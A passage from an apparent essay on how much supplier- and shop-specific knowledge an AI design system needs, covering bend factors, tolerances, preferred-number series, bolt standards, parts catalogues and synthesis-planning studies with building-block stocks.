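| Air bending | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Bottoming | 0.42 | 0.44 |

When the material changes first, it adds 0.05 and the method adds 0.06. In the opposite order, the method adds 0.09 and the material adds 0.02. Because the two effects interact, no single figure for the method's share of the error is correct, but the share is between 55% and 82%. The second part of The Fabricator's *Analyzing the k-factor in sheet metal bending* cites research in which switching from air bending to bottoming raised K by 15%, close to the table's rise from 0.38 to 0.44.

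Sources disagree about how the material affects K. In the METU table K rises with hardness, while Benson writes that it falls. The manufacturer Fictiv gives 0.40 to 0.45 for steel, but SendCutSend, an online metal-cutting company, publishes values of 0.32 to 0.40 for mild steel. Some of these figures probably reflect the measuring shops' own practices as well as the behaviour of the metal.

Even the radius in the formula is partly the shop's choice, because in air bending it depends largely on the width of the die the shop uses. Benson (2021), in *Predicting an air-formed radius on the press brake, and k-factor research*, puts the radius at 15% to 17% of the die opening for cold-rolled steel. At 16%, an 18 mm die gives a radius of 2.9 mm and a 24 mm die gives 3.8 mm, whatever the drawing specifies.

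SendCutSend's table shows the effect of changing dies. For mild steel, the company uses a 16 mm die at 3.0 mm thickness and a 25 mm die at 3.4 mm. K falls from 0.38 to 0.32, and the shortest flange it can form increases from 11.8 mm to 18.8 mm because the sheet has to span the wider opening. The steel itself does not change abruptly between those thicknesses. An 18 mm flange on the thicker sheet would satisfy Fictiv's rule of four times the thickness, but SendCutSend could not form it. A folding machine, which has no such die, can make shorter flanges than either rule suggests.

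Shop-specific numbers also go out of date. In *Calculating k-factors for the press brake*, Benson (2023) answers a reader whose company had to recalculate its K values and redraw the flat patterns of all its bent parts after buying a new bending machine.

However, this knowledge can easily be written down, unlike the know-how that Polanyi thought nobody could put into words. A shop can find its own K by bending and measuring three test pieces, and SendCutSend's whole table would fit in a customer's request. A designer can avoid K by sending the folded shape and letting the shop work out the flat pattern. The minimum flange is harder to avoid because it restricts the folded shape itself.

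### Tolerances

No two parts come out exactly the same size, so a drawing gives each important dimension a tolerance, such as 30 mm ± 0.1 mm. Whether a shop can hold a tolerance depends on how much its parts vary, which is called its process capability. A common measure is Cp = (U − L)/(6σ), where U and L are the largest and smallest acceptable sizes and σ is the standard deviation of the sizes the shop produces.

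Suppose σ is 0.02 mm. A tolerance of ±0.1 mm then gives a Cp of 1.67, and if the errors follow a bell curve centred on the target, fewer than one part in a million will be out of tolerance. Tightening the tolerance to ±0.02 mm reduces Cp to 0.33, and the shop will scrap about a third of its parts.

σ depends partly on physics and partly on the shop. An aluminium part 100 mm long grows by about 0.0023 mm for each degree of warming in any shop. A ten-degree swing would use up more than the 0.02 mm on one side of the tighter tolerance, but a shop with good temperature control avoids such swings. Machine wear and the way the operator clamps the part also affect σ. Protolabs' *Design for Machining Toolkit* lists tolerances of about ±0.1 mm from the company's own machines and down to ±0.020 mm through its network of partners, so which company makes the part can depend on the tolerance on the drawing.

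Deylami and colleagues wanted to include tolerances in automatic checking. They wrote a program that generated 300,000 designs and labelled each one using textbook rules and the sizes of commercially available tools. They placed half of the designs close to the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable. Their network reached an AUC of 0.992 for holes, 0.984 for pockets and 0.941 for parts with both.

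These scores measure how well the network recovered the program's own rules, which are much simpler than the conditions in a real workshop. The most influential tolerance was the upper limit on depth, which matters because of geometry. A hole that is allowed to go deeper may break the depth-to-diameter rule or leave too little metal underneath. The network receives no value of σ or any other description of the shop, so its output for a ±0.02 mm tolerance is the same whether the part is going to Protolabs' own machines or to a specialist partner.

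### How much of a design guide is physics?

Hubs often gives two values for the same feature, a recommended or typical value and a feasible one. The ratio between them roughly measures how far a shop can go beyond the first value with better tools and more money.

| Feature of a machined part | Recommended or typical | Feasible | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest hole | 2.5 mm | 0.05 mm | 50 |
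| Deepest hole | 4 × diameter | 40 × diameter | 10 |
| Tolerance | ±0.1 mm | ±0.02 mm | 5 |
| Thinnest metal wall | 0.8 mm | 0.5 mm | 1.6 |

Some shops can go beyond the recommended values, so those values are not physical limits. Walls have the least room for improvement, which fits with the distorted test part, since a better cutter does little to stiffen the metal it cuts. The feasible values also change over time because, as Hubs notes, machine and tool makers keep extending what is possible. Inside corners always have a radius, and a tool has to be able to reach whatever it cuts. These are the only statements in the guide that hold in every milling shop, and they contain no numbers.

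Other guides agree with Hubs more closely than one would expect if the numbers varied freely between shops. Xometry also recommends holes no deeper than four diameters, allows ten at extra cost, and gives 2.5 mm as the smallest tool on most machines. American Micro Industries gives the same 4, 10 and 40 as Hubs. Some guides may have copied others, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate tests would be. Protolabs, which describes its own machines, gives numbers that differ more from the others.

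Hubs compiled its advice from many machining companies, and its recommended values are best read as describing what an ordinary shop can do without trouble, rather than physical limits or one supplier's rules. A designer who follows them gives up deep holes and tight corners but gets parts that most shops can make, so the design needs to include less information about who will build it. The 2.5 mm minimum cutter size at most machine shops is still institutional knowledge, but a developer could supply the main figures for milling and drilling in about a dozen lines, without naming a person or company.

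## Standard parts and stock sizes

A workshop buys some parts, such as bolts, bearings and resistors, and makes others from plate, tube or bar sold in stock sizes. Designers pick both the bought parts and the stock from lists. Choosing something unlisted sometimes only adds expense, as with the bracket's 6.4 mm bolts. But a ball bearing with an 8.3 mm bore is practically unobtainable, because grinding its hardened rings only makes sense in large batches.

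The names of stock sizes don't always match their actual dimensions. Ordinary half-inch steel pipe is 21.3 mm across on the outside and about 16 mm on the inside, and a North American "two-by-four" measures 1.5 by 3.5 inches.

### Preferred numbers

Each extra bolt diameter needs its own thread pitches, lengths, head shapes and drill bits, all of which have to be made and stored. Manufacturers therefore want few sizes, while designers want a size close to the one they calculated. Spacing sizes at equal intervals is a poor compromise because the excess is proportionally larger at the small end. If plate came in every whole millimetre from 1 to 10, a designer who needed 1.1 mm would have to buy plate 82% too thick, while one who needed 9.1 mm would get plate only 10% too thick. If each size is instead a fixed multiple of the one below it, the worst-case percentage excess is about the same across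 the range.

Charles Renard, a French army engineer who worked on balloons, proposed a system of standard sizes in about 1877, and its modern form is the international standard ISO 3. Its R10 series divides the range from 1 to 10 into ten steps, with each number about 26% larger than the last: 1, 1.25, 1.6, 2, 2.5, 3.15, 4, 5, 6.3 and 8. A designer who rounds up to the next size in the series gets one at most 28% larger than needed.

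Metric bolt diameters nearly follow the R10 series. From 5 to 20 mm the series gives 5, 6.3, 8, 10, 12.5, 16 and 20, and the most common bolts are 5, 6, 8, 10, 12, 16 and 20 mm. A system that had the series but no information about bolts would get five of the seven sizes right.

### Deriving the resistor values

Resistors and capacitors use the E series of standard values, defined in the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 60063, *Preferred number series for resistors and capacitors* (current edition 2015). The number after the E is the number of values in each tenfold range, which depends on the components' accuracy.

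A 100-ohm resistor with a 10% tolerance may measure anything from 90 to 110 ohms, so there is little point in also selling a 105-ohm one. To leave no gaps, the top of each resistor's range must reach the bottom of the next, so neighbouring values can differ by a ratio of at most 1.1/0.9, or 1.222. Covering a tenfold range takes ln 10 / ln 1.222 = 11.5 steps, which rounds up to the twelve values of the E12 series. For 20% resistors, the ratio is 1.5 and six values are enough. *Preferred values for resistors and capacitors*, a page from the synthesizer maker North Coast Synthesis, derives the six values this way but needs "a little bit of fudging" to reach the official ones.

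The exact E12 values should be 10^(i/12), with i running from 0 to 11. Rounded to two digits, seven of them match the standard. The other five do not:

| Exact value | Correctly rounded | Standard value | Standard compared with exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.61 | 2.6 | 2.7 | +3.4% |
| 3.16 | 3.2 | 3.3 | +4.4% |
| 3.83 | 3.8 | 3.9 | +1.8% |
| 4.64 | 4.6 | 4.7 | +1.3% |
| 8.25 | 8.3 | 8.2 | −0.7% |

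Some standard resistor values differ from the correctly rounded ones for historical reasons, which even a clever designer would be unlikely to work out from the numbers. American radio manufacturers adopted a set of preferred values in 1936, and when committees drew up the international standard around 1950, they thought it impractical to change some values already in use. Careless rounding doesn't account for all the differences, because 3.1 and 3.2 are both closer to the exact value of 3.16 than the standard 3.3 is. Better coverage doesn't explain them either. With 10% tolerances the standard values leave two small gaps, from 1.32 to 1.35 and from 2.42 to 2.43, and the correctly rounded values would also leave two. DIN's *Preferred number series for resistors and capacitors*, the German edition of the standard, describes the values as "rounded or derived", which covers both the correctly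 rounded values and the others.

A system that knew the formula would have little left to learn, because each standard value is either the correctly rounded result or 0.1 away from it. Marking all twelve values as "up", "down" or "unchanged" takes 19 bits. The finer E96 series, common for 1% resistors, follows the formula exactly and contains 2.61, 3.16, 3.83, 4.64 and 8.25. A designer who used only the formula would therefore specify real resistors, but from a more precise range than the job needed.

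Such mistakes are also easy to repair. According to a teaching page from the University of St Andrews, when engineers calculate values such as 149 or 255,334 ohms, the manufacturer usually fits the closest listed value. In the E12 series, those would be 150 and 270,000 ohms. A buyer asked for 3.2 kilohms could similarly supply 3.3, a change of 3% in a part that may be 10% off its marked value.

### An M12 bolt

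Bolt sizes are harder to vary, because a bolt has to fit another part. Suppose a bolt of strength class 8.8, a common grade of steel, must carry a steady pull of 45 kN. The steel can take 580 N per square millimetre without permanent stretching, so the bolt needs an effective area of 77.6 mm². For a thread of diameter d and pitch p, the effective area is π/4 × (d − 0.938p)². Mechanics can then constrain most of the dimensions, but it rarely determines them.

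| Dimension | What mechanics requires | Standard M12 |
|---|---|---|
| Diameter | At least 11.6 mm, at the standard pitch | 12 mm |
| Pitch | Below about 3.5 mm, or the nut could unwind under a steady load | 1.75 mm |
| Height of nut | At least 9.9 mm, or the thread could strip before the bolt breaks | 10.8 mm |
| Width of nut | Enough for a spanner to grip and to avoid crushing the part below | 18 mm |
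| Direction of thread | Nothing | Clockwise to tighten |

The pitch limit is based on an assumed friction coefficient of 0.1, and the nut height on the assumption that nut and bolt are equally strong. *Development of a neural network to recognize standards and features* (2022) gives the nut's standard height and width in an example assembly. Under an older German standard, DIN 934, the same nut was 19 mm wide and worked well with a different spanner.

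A bolt with a 1.8 mm pitch would be almost exactly as strong as a standard M12, but because its pitch is 3% off, it would jam in a standard nut after a few turns. A 3% difference, which hardly matters in a resistor, makes the bolt useless, and mechanical reasoning would not warn the designer about it.

### Standards, catalogues and stock

The pitch of an M12 bolt is public and the same for every maker. Other facts about bought parts apply only to one company or only for a short time. It helps to keep these three kinds of facts separate.

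| Layer | Example | Where it usually appears | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open standard | M6 thread with 1 mm pitch | Drawing | Decades |
| Catalogue entry | One maker's part number for a voltage regulator | Bill of materials | Years |
| Live fact | In stock, available from only one maker, or discontinued | Distributor's database | Hours to months |

A drawing can reveal the standard without naming it. A 6.6 mm hole is the normal clearance hole for an M6 bolt, so anyone who knows the convention can infer the bolt size from the hole. *Development of a neural network to recognize standards and features* automated this inference, using the shapes in a CAD file to recover full designations such as "ISO 4762 - M5x30 - 8.8". The 8.8 is the strength class, which doesn't affect a screw's shape, so it must have come from another source, perhaps a default value.

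A bill of materials, the list of everything that goes into a product, often reveals the catalogue layer because it gives manufacturers and part numbers. Neither document normally records live facts, though a list of approved substitutes suggests that somebody was worried about supply.

The layers also differ greatly in size. IEC 60063 is 20 pages long. *Real-Time BOM Decision-Making Made Simple*, from Octopart, a search service for electronic parts, reports more than 95 million parts from over 11,000 manufacturers, and more than 208 million sales offers processed every day. A developer could read the whole standard before training a model on it, but nobody could check all of Octopart's catalogue that way, and the catalogue names companies throughout.

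### Standard sizes in CAD data

Training data would include standard sizes even without the catalogues, because designers have already used them in their drawings. *JoinABLe* (2021) introduced a dataset of 8,251 assemblies, containing 154,468 parts, from users of the CAD program Fusion 360. The dataset includes fasteners and records the diameter and type of each hole, and every component has a field for a part number. The paper also presented a neural network that predicts where two parts join. Of the features tested, edge length improved its predictions most, probably because the length of a circular edge determines its radius, which helps the network match bolts to holes.

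Holes are also very common. *Automatic assembly modeling through attention-based assembly feature mate prediction* (2026) extracted 106,493 joining features from 43,646 parts, and 88% were holes. The text in CAD files can be more informative than the shapes. *What's in a Name?* (2023) found that 47% of the solids in ABC, a large public CAD dataset, had names other than the software's defaults.

Researchers remove some of this information by accident when they clean the data. *AutoMate* (2021) started with 255,213 assemblies and kept 92,529 after removing duplicates, many of which came from people reusing the same sub-assemblies. Removing them hides how often each part is used. *AutoBrep* (2025) compared parts after scaling them to the same overall size, so two washers with the same name and proportions could count as duplicates even if one was twice as wide. *BRepNet* (2021) rescaled every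 solid so that its longest side was 2 units, which removes absolute sizes.

Rescaling preserves proportions, though. An M6 nut is 1.67 times as wide as its thread and an M12 nut only 1.5 times, so a network could still learn to tell them apart without their actual sizes. Synthetic data can still draw on catalogues. *Zero-to-CAD* (2026) used a language model to write CAD programs without real CAD data, but took its 65 part categories from surveys of engineering catalogues and manufacturing databases.

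### AI systems that pick parts

Language models have a poor record of recalling parts. *Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design* (Wilhelm, Zhou and Napp, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which a model asked to source parts for a quadcopter and other machines chose some components that didn't exist. *CircuitLM* (Al Hasan, Raiyan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model inventing a pin called "LEDPIN" on a board where the real label is "D13".

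The best measurement of such inventions concerns factory workstations rather than parts. *Template-as-Ontology* (2026) tested the model Qwen3-32B on 72 queries about simulated factories. In 31 of its answers, the model used identifiers that did not exist, such as "BOND-1" for the station "S4". When the software accepted only identifiers from a valid list, the number of inventions fell to zero, as it would for any model.

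Recent design systems mostly keep the part list outside the model. Al Hasan and colleagues' system looks parts up in a database that initially held 50 components. If a requested part is missing, the system stops and prompts a person. *HWE-Bench* (2026), a test of circuit-board design, supplies a library of datasheets. *ASSEMCAD* (2026), which designs mechanical assemblies, calls existing code libraries for its screws, nuts, washers, bearings and gears.

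When models can't use invented parts, their remaining errors are mostly engineering errors. In *pcbGPT*, King, Kehrberg and colleagues (2026) had four models design circuits using datasheets and the parts library of KiCad, a free circuit-board program. The software rejected any part missing from the library. GPT-5.3-Codex, the best of the four, matched the reference circuit in 90% of single attempts, and in 72% on the hardest tasks. A human grader judged that 115 of the 400 circuits from all four models did not work. Of those, 59% had a missing, unnecessary or wrong supporting component, 40% had wrong connections between subsystems, and 34% had a supporting component of the wrong value (one circuit could have several faults). Typical mistakes were a missing capacitor beside a chip or the wrong resistor in a voltage regulator. However, the automatic score compares each circuit with a reference,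 so a discontinued chip that appeared in both would pass.

Wilhelm and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 full catalogues and asked it to choose parts for a quadcopter and a small wheeled robot. Of its 30 designs, 23 broke at least one requirement, and nobody could fully judge the other seven because the catalogue lacked a necessary property. Many motors, for instance, had no figure for continuous power. Peak power was sometimes available, but a motor can't sustain its peak.

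Their alternative is directly relevant to engineering-only AI. GPT-5.5 wrote equations describing a good robot, and a conventional solver searched the catalogues for combinations that satisfied them. To draft the equations, the model needed only the types of component, the names and units of their properties, and how often the catalogue filled in each property, not the parts themselves. People still had to correct the equations, and only 7 of the 34 best designs for the wheeled robot satisfied an independent expert's equations. The largest disagreement was over batteries, because the expert counted all of the listed energy as usable and the other equations did not.

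These systems also run on general language models, so none is a clean test of a designer without institutional knowledge. But they show that a system can get its part list from an external source, and that this works better than relying on memory.

### Would a plain table be enough?

A part list would reveal the least if it gave sizes without names or prices. *RoboBuilder* (2026) comes close to this. Its AI agents build robots from one owner's box of standard parts, and the list gives each part's geometry, its mass and the number of pieces in the box. Only the number changes as the owner's stock changes. A checker rejects designs that use parts the owner doesn't have, or too many of one kind.

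For bolts, plate, pipe and ordinary resistors, a table like this would solve most of the problem. It would need to mark the common sizes, because the metric thread standard includes M7 bolts, which are much harder to buy than M6 or M8. Leaving out prices matters more when the designer has to choose between different kinds of part, such as a thicker plate or an extra bolt, though a rough cost grade from 1 to 5 would make up for much of the missing information.

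A table describing a microchip would need more than sizes. The chip's designer chose what each pin does, and a circuit has to follow that choice exactly, so the table would have to include the pin layout, the voltage limits and the supporting components the chip needs. A developer could still replace the maker's name with "regulator 17". That label would mean nothing to a system that had never seen a datasheet, but a general language model might recognise the chip from its pins.

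A system can have the standard sizes and still draw the parts incorrectly. In *GOPR-CAD*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well systems draw standard parts, using 300 requests based on *Machinery's Handbook*, a reference book for machinists. A table of sizes would not help with the checks on features and their arrangement. DeepSeek-V4 passed 24.6% of these checks when it wrote CAD code directly, while a system in which a language model chose from a fixed library of drawing operations passed 82.7%.

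#### When the table ages

Each layer goes out of date at a different rate. The E12 values have not changed since the first international standard in 1952. The 2015 revision mainly changed the explanations, and IEC lists a "stability date" of 2033 for the current edition. A table of bolt sizes would last almost as long. A designer using the old 19 mm nut width would leave slightly too much room for an 18 mm nut.

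Catalogue entries expire much faster. Fleischer (2026), in *How Component Obsolescence Feeds the Counterfeit Supply Chain*, cites a count by the data company Z2Data of roughly 473,000 electronic parts that reached the end of their production life in 2023, down from 750,000 in 2022. The 2023 count is about 1/200 of Octopart's 95 million parts, though the two companies count different collections. A typical product contains many parts. If each of 100 parts had a 1 in 200 chance of disappearing in a year, the product would lose at least one part in about 39% of years.

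Krawczyk et al. (2025), in *OpenScout v1.1 mobile robot*, checked the published files for an open-source robot and found that its wheels had gone out of production, although the drawings still described a working robot. A designer using an old parts table would keep specifying those wheels because the table does not show which parts have been discontinued, and the buyer would be the first to find out. Replacing the wheels may then require changing the axles or body height. Columns for the date of the last check and the number of makers would reduce the risk without naming anyone.

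Long-lived products also need a forecast of how long their parts will be available. *Enhancing Obsolescence Forecasting with Deep Generative Data Augmentation* (2025) describes systems that have to run for several decades, though most of their components have much shorter lives. Saad, Mrabah and colleagues, some of whom work for the French railway company SNCF, used four language models to predict which components would become obsolete. *Zero-Shot Learning for Obsolescence Risk Forecasting* (2025) reports that their predictions were effective on two real datasets. Predicting when a manufacturer will drop a product is much closer to modelling an institution than knowing the width of a nut is. However, a separate system could make the forecast and add only "expected years of supply" to the table.

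Regular updates carry a smaller risk. A system given many editions of the table could compare them and learn which kinds of part disappear and when, even with every name removed. Drexler's resets would prevent this if each task came with only the latest edition.

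## How designs change when the supplier changes

One can test how the supplier affects a design by giving a design system the same task with two suppliers' parts tables and comparing the results. The sets of designs that real suppliers can build usually overlap, so only a test can show how much the supplier matters. Engineers have tried this with machine shops' prices and waiting times, and chemists with the ingredients on a laboratory's shelves.

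### Thirteen quotes for a rocket part

The mechanical test is an early demonstration from Carnegie Mellon University and the aerospace company Lockheed Martin. Chen, Joglekar and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Manufacturing*, described a system that collects quotes from suppliers before it designs anything. An engineer enters the loads, the space available, the limits on mass, cost and delivery time, and the processes and materials to consider. For each combination of process, material and supplier, the system then goes through five steps:

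1. It creates 13 trial parts by filling the available space evenly with material, at densities from completely solid down to 0.5%. Nobody would want these parts, but the software can produce them almost instantly.
2. It estimates the time and cost of making each one at standard rates. Printing time depends on mass, for instance, and milling time on how much material the cutter has to remove.
3. It sends the estimates to scheduling software at the supplier, which fits the job in around existing orders, allows for slow machines and missing material, and returns a cost and a lead time.
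4. It fits one straight line from volume to cost and another from volume to lead time.
5. It drops the combination if the lines show that no part could meet the limits. Otherwise it looks for the stiffest shape within them and gets a proper quote for the result.

The straight line that describes a supplier's prices affects the shape of the part. Suppose one printing company's line is $20,000 plus $5,000 for every 1% of the space that the part fills. With a limit of $75,000, the part can fill 11% of the space. If a rival charges the same $20,000 but $7,000 per 1%, the part can fill less than 8%, so it has to be thinner and will bend more. In milling, lighter parts are more expensive, because a machinist starts with a solid block and charges for removing material. When the system designed a milled bracket in ABS, a common plastic, the solid block already met every limit, so the best design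 was the uncut block.

The larger test was to design a mount connecting a rocket engine to a fuel tank one metre across. Chen and colleagues set up three suppliers. Supplier A milled and cut, B printed, and C did both at higher prices. They ran the design with three sets of limits, and before the last run they made milling at supplier A much cheaper and faster.

| Limits on mass, cost and time | Milling at supplier A | Feasible options |
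|---|---|---|
| 500 kg, $175,000, 61 days | Normal | Printing in aluminium, titanium or ABS; milling or cutting in aluminium or ABS |
| 50 kg, $75,000, 61 days | Normal | Printing in aluminium or ABS |
| 75 kg, $25,000, 10 days | Cheap and fast | Milling in aluminium or ABS |

Between the last two rows, the answer switches completely from printing to milling, but both the supplier and the limits changed. The new time limit alone ruled out printing, because no supplier could start printing within ten days. Milling probably became feasible only with the cheaper supplier. It had already failed under limits of $75,000 and two months, and raising the mass limit from 50 to 75 kg saves only 25 kg of cutting, which is unlikely to bring the price under $25,000.

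A comparison between suppliers B and C is cleaner, because both printed the mount in aluminium under the same limits. C cost more and took longer, so the mount optimised for C was less stiff. The objection to engineering-only AI predicts this effect, although here it made the part somewhat worse rather than unbuildable.

All three suppliers were simulated, mostly by setting costs and stock levels to "low" or "high". A supplier that researchers make dramatically cheaper will naturally win the work, so the test cannot show how often real suppliers differ enough to change a part. The physics is also thin. The software ignores the size of the milling cutter, so the bracket with square inside corners would pass. It checks stiffness but not stress or heat, which is how a plastic rocket engine mount came to be on the list of feasible designs. (Chen and colleagues suggest choosing aluminium for thermal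 reasons.)

### How little the designer needed to know

For a given process and material, the optimiser represents a supplier with four numbers, the slope and intercept of each line. A designer can therefore compare a thousand variants of a new part without getting a thousand quotes. Thirteen were enough here because volume predicts cost fairly well. The lines are only approximate, though, which is partly why the printed aluminium mount came to $77,252, about 3% over its limit. For flat cutting, where cost depends more on the area of the cut than on the volume of the part, the estimates were so cautious that the system rejected some options that would have worked.

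The supplier's order book, machine list and stock levels stay with the supplier. Chen and colleagues arranged this to protect business information, and it would also suit a developer who wanted to keep that information from an AI system. The optimiser uses a neural network only to represent the shape of one part. It starts afresh for each design, so nothing about a supplier carries over to the next job.

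Later projects apply the idea to aircraft and electronics. *Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization With Mixed-categorical Design Variables for Expensive-to-evaluate Aeronautical Applications*, a 2025 paper on aircraft design, includes a tailplane example in which an optimiser selects production sites to balance cost, time, quality, supply risk and fuel consumption. The paper's first results mostly concern the choice of sites, so they show less about how the tailplane's shape changes in response.

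*Automating Capacitor Part Selection with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) isolates the supplier's effect better because it keeps the circuit's electrical requirements fixed and varies only the price of a single capacitor. At each price, its method reselects the capacitors for a whole electronic device and counts how many of that part the new design uses, which produces a demand curve. Above a certain price, the design no longer uses the part, so a buyer can reject any higher quote.

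### Working back from a molecule

Chemists have tested the effect of a stock list on far more designs. To make a new drug-like molecule, a laboratory buys small molecules called building blocks, then joins and alters them in a series of reactions. Synthesis planning software works backwards from the target, splitting it into simpler and simpler molecules until all of them are in stock. Aspirin, for example, can be made in one step from salicylic acid and acetic anhydride. A laboratory without salicylic acid has to start from something simpler, such as phenol, and needs an extra reaction.

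*Rethinking Molecule Synthesizability with Chain-of-Reaction* (Lee, Kreis and colleagues, 2025) defines synthesizable molecules as those that a given set of reactions can produce from a given set of building blocks. This is very close to the buildable set B(P, S), with the reactions as P and the building blocks as S. The match isn't perfect, because the reactions a laboratory can run depend on its equipment and chemists as well as on nature.

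In *Generate what you can make*, Hassen, Šícho and colleagues (2025) kept the reactions fixed and changed only the stock. They compared Leiden University's own collection of 5,955 building blocks with a list of 17.4 million commercially available compounds. For each stock, they ran the same planning program on several collections of drug-like molecules, the largest with 200,000, and allowed it up to 15 minutes per molecule.

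The program found routes for about 60% of the targets with the Leiden stock and about 70% with the commercial one. The gap was around 12 percentage points on most of the collections and 17 on the smallest. Routes from the Leiden stock were also two reactions longer on average.

So much extra stock makes little difference partly because a small set of blocks can be combined in many ways. The 5,955 blocks form 17.7 million possible pairs, slightly more than the number of compounds on the commercial list. Most pairs won't react usefully, and those that do will mostly give compounds that aren't on the list. Still, the number of pairs makes it less surprising that one or two extra reactions can make up for the absence of millions of commercial compounds.

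If each reaction turns 80% of the material into the desired product, two extra reactions leave only 64% of it, and somebody has to run both and purify their products. The percentages also count routes found on a computer, some of which would fail in a laboratory, and they leave out any molecules the program could have solved with more time.

Hassen and colleagues found no distinct type of molecule that was out of reach of the small stock. The failures and the longer routes were spread fairly evenly across the drug-like molecules they tested. The 12-point loss therefore applies to fairly ordinary drug candidates, and more unusual targets may depend more on the stock. *RetroTAC* (2026) studied PROTACs, large molecules that cause a cell to destroy a chosen protein, and found that the quality of the routes depended primarily on the collection of building blocks, with some collections suiting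 PROTACs better than others.

### Two stocks, two sets of candidates

The planning test used existing molecules, but Hassen and colleagues also wanted to know whether the stock would affect the design of new ones. A full route search can take minutes or hours, which is too slow to repeat for every molecule a generator proposes. They therefore trained a fast classifier to predict whether the search would succeed with a particular stock. About 10,000 examples were enough for acceptable accuracy, and they say a laboratory could rebuild the classifier within a day if its stock changed.

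One generator was trained using a classifier for the Leiden stock, and another using a classifier for the commercial stock. Both also had to produce molecules that a separate model predicted were likely to block MGLL, a human enzyme. Each generator then produced 100,000 molecules, of which typically 20,000 to 30,000 were predicted to be active and had a complete synthesis route.

Only 1,124 of the successful molecules came from both generators, roughly 4% to 6% of each set. When the researchers grouped all the molecules by structure, they got two distinct clusters, one for each generator. The generators produced some of the same central structures but attached different parts to them.

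The comparison included only molecules with a route from the Leiden stock. The second generator could therefore have proposed the same molecules as the first, but nothing in its training favoured them. Designs must differ when the sets of buildable molecules don't overlap. Here they differed without having to, because a design system optimises for what is easy to make as well as for what is possible. A stock list can therefore influence designs even when a different supplier could have made them.

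The strength of the mark is less certain. The classifier for the commercial stock performed poorly on generated molecules: its predictions had a correlation of only 0.26 with the results of the full search, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Most of the other classifiers scored around 0.5. A generator trained on bad predictions may drift towards odd molecules for reasons unrelated to any catalogue. The two sets also overlapped more when the researchers used classifiers trained on 200,000 molecules instead of 10,000. The figure of 1,124 is also hard to interpret on its own, because there are so many possible molecules that two generators trained for the same stock might share only a small fraction of their output.

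Hassen and colleagues then made three of the molecules designed for the Leiden stock. The suggested routes worked for all three, and one of the molecules blocked the enzyme well enough to count as a starting point for a drug. But the chemists had chosen molecules that needed only one or two reactions. Of the 20,055 candidates they started from, fewer than a quarter had a route of five reactions or fewer. The experiment is good evidence that the short routes work, but it did not test long routes, which are the main drawback of a small stock.

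### Where the catalogue is kept

The Leiden classifier had to learn about the stock from examples. Other systems store part of this information in a neural network and part in a separate list. This division matters to anyone who wants to control what the network learns.

Gao, Luo and Coley (2024), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Navigating Synthesizable Chemical Space*, describe SynFormer, a system that designs molecules using 115 types of reaction and the 223,244 building blocks that the chemical supplier Enamine had in stock in the United States on 1 October 2023. SynFormer writes recipes of up to five reactions instead of generating molecules directly, so each design comes with a proposed way to make it. Gao, Luo and Coley estimate that the blocks and reactions could give more than 10^60 different molecules.

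SynFormer depends on the catalogue in two ways. Gao and colleagues trained the network on random recipes that used Enamine's blocks, which fitted its parameters to that stock. To choose a block for a new recipe, the network produces a 2,048-bit description, and the software finds the closest match in the catalogue. An operator could swap the catalogue quickly, but the network's parameters would still reflect the old one. Gao and colleagues describe the swap as simple, but as a step before retraining.

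Those habits show up in SynFormer's results. It found recipes for 66% of a sample of molecules that Enamine offers to make to order, but for only 20% of a sample from ChEMBL, a public database of biologically active molecules. Some of the ChEMBL molecules may need blocks or reactions that SynFormer doesn't have. Gao and colleagues also warn that it may be limited to somewhat flat molecules and unsuitable for complex natural products. They attribute this partly to their reaction rules and partly to Enamine's blocks, which the company designed for combining into large libraries. A supplier's commercial strategy can therefore affect the shape of a molecule, even if neither the network nor its user has any information about it.

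A network can also work with a stock of building blocks it has never seen. *Generative Flows on Synthetic Pathway for Drug Design* (2024) reports training a generator with 100,000 blocks and then replacing them with 100,000 others, all structurally dissimilar to the originals. Without retraining, the generator produced molecules with a similar spread of scores for drug-likeness and predicted binding to a protein. Most of its useful knowledge must have been about how to choose and combine whatever blocks were on the list.

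*Synthesis-driven design of 3D molecules for structure-based drug discovery using geometric transformers* (Li, Pei and Lai, 2023) uses a stricter method. Its network builds molecules atom by atom, while a lookup tree of purchasable blocks removes any choice that would lead to something nobody sells. The tree enforces the catalogue, but the catalogue also has some influence on the network, which was trained on molecules assembled from Enamine's blocks.

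In *Generative Molecular Design with Steerable and Granular Synthesizability Control* (2025), Guo, Sabanza-Gil and colleagues started with a general model trained on 88 million molecules from a public database. For each new task, they tuned the model with rewards from a route-planning program, which could use any stock they chose. They used Enamine's American stock for one task and its European stock for another without repeating the general training. They selected six molecules from a run that used the European stock and made all six in the laboratory, with minor changes to the routes. Two bound to the target protein. The tuning adjusts the model to a particular stock, but an operator could discard the tuned copy afterwards, as in Drexler's scheme.

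A filter can also restrict a general language model to building blocks that are on sale. *LLM-Guided Dynamic Action Spaces for Synthesizable Molecular Optimization* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model suggests building blocks and the software discards any that do not exactly match an entry in Enamine's catalogue. Even with this filter, the system scored best on 11 of 14 design tasks when compared with six other methods, including SynFormer.

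### A stock list that keeps moving

Enamine's stock differs between regions and changes over time. Enamine announced the 2016 figure below, and the later figures come from the studies by Gao and Guo and their colleagues.

| Date | Region | Building blocks in stock |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | United States | Just over 50,000 |
| October 2023 | United States | 223,244 |
| February 2025 | United States | 231,472 |
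| February 2025 | Europe | 156,510 |
| September 2025 | Europe | About 180,000 |

The American list grew by less than 4% in the 16 months to February 2025, while the European list grew by about 15% over the next seven months. These are net figures, so they don't show any blocks that sold out while others were added. In February 2025 the American list was nearly 50% longer than the European one, so a generator tuned to American stock could propose molecules whose ingredients a European laboratory would have to wait for.

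Updating a generator need not take long. In *Synthesizable Molecular Generation via Soft-constrained GFlowNets with Rich Chemical Priors* (2026), researchers trained a generator, then tightened the rules on what counts as makeable. They relabelled molecules that the system had already generated and evaluated, then gave the generator 100 more training updates. That test concerned new chemical rules, but the same approach should work when a supplier stops selling a building block, because relabelling only requires checking each molecule against the new constraint.

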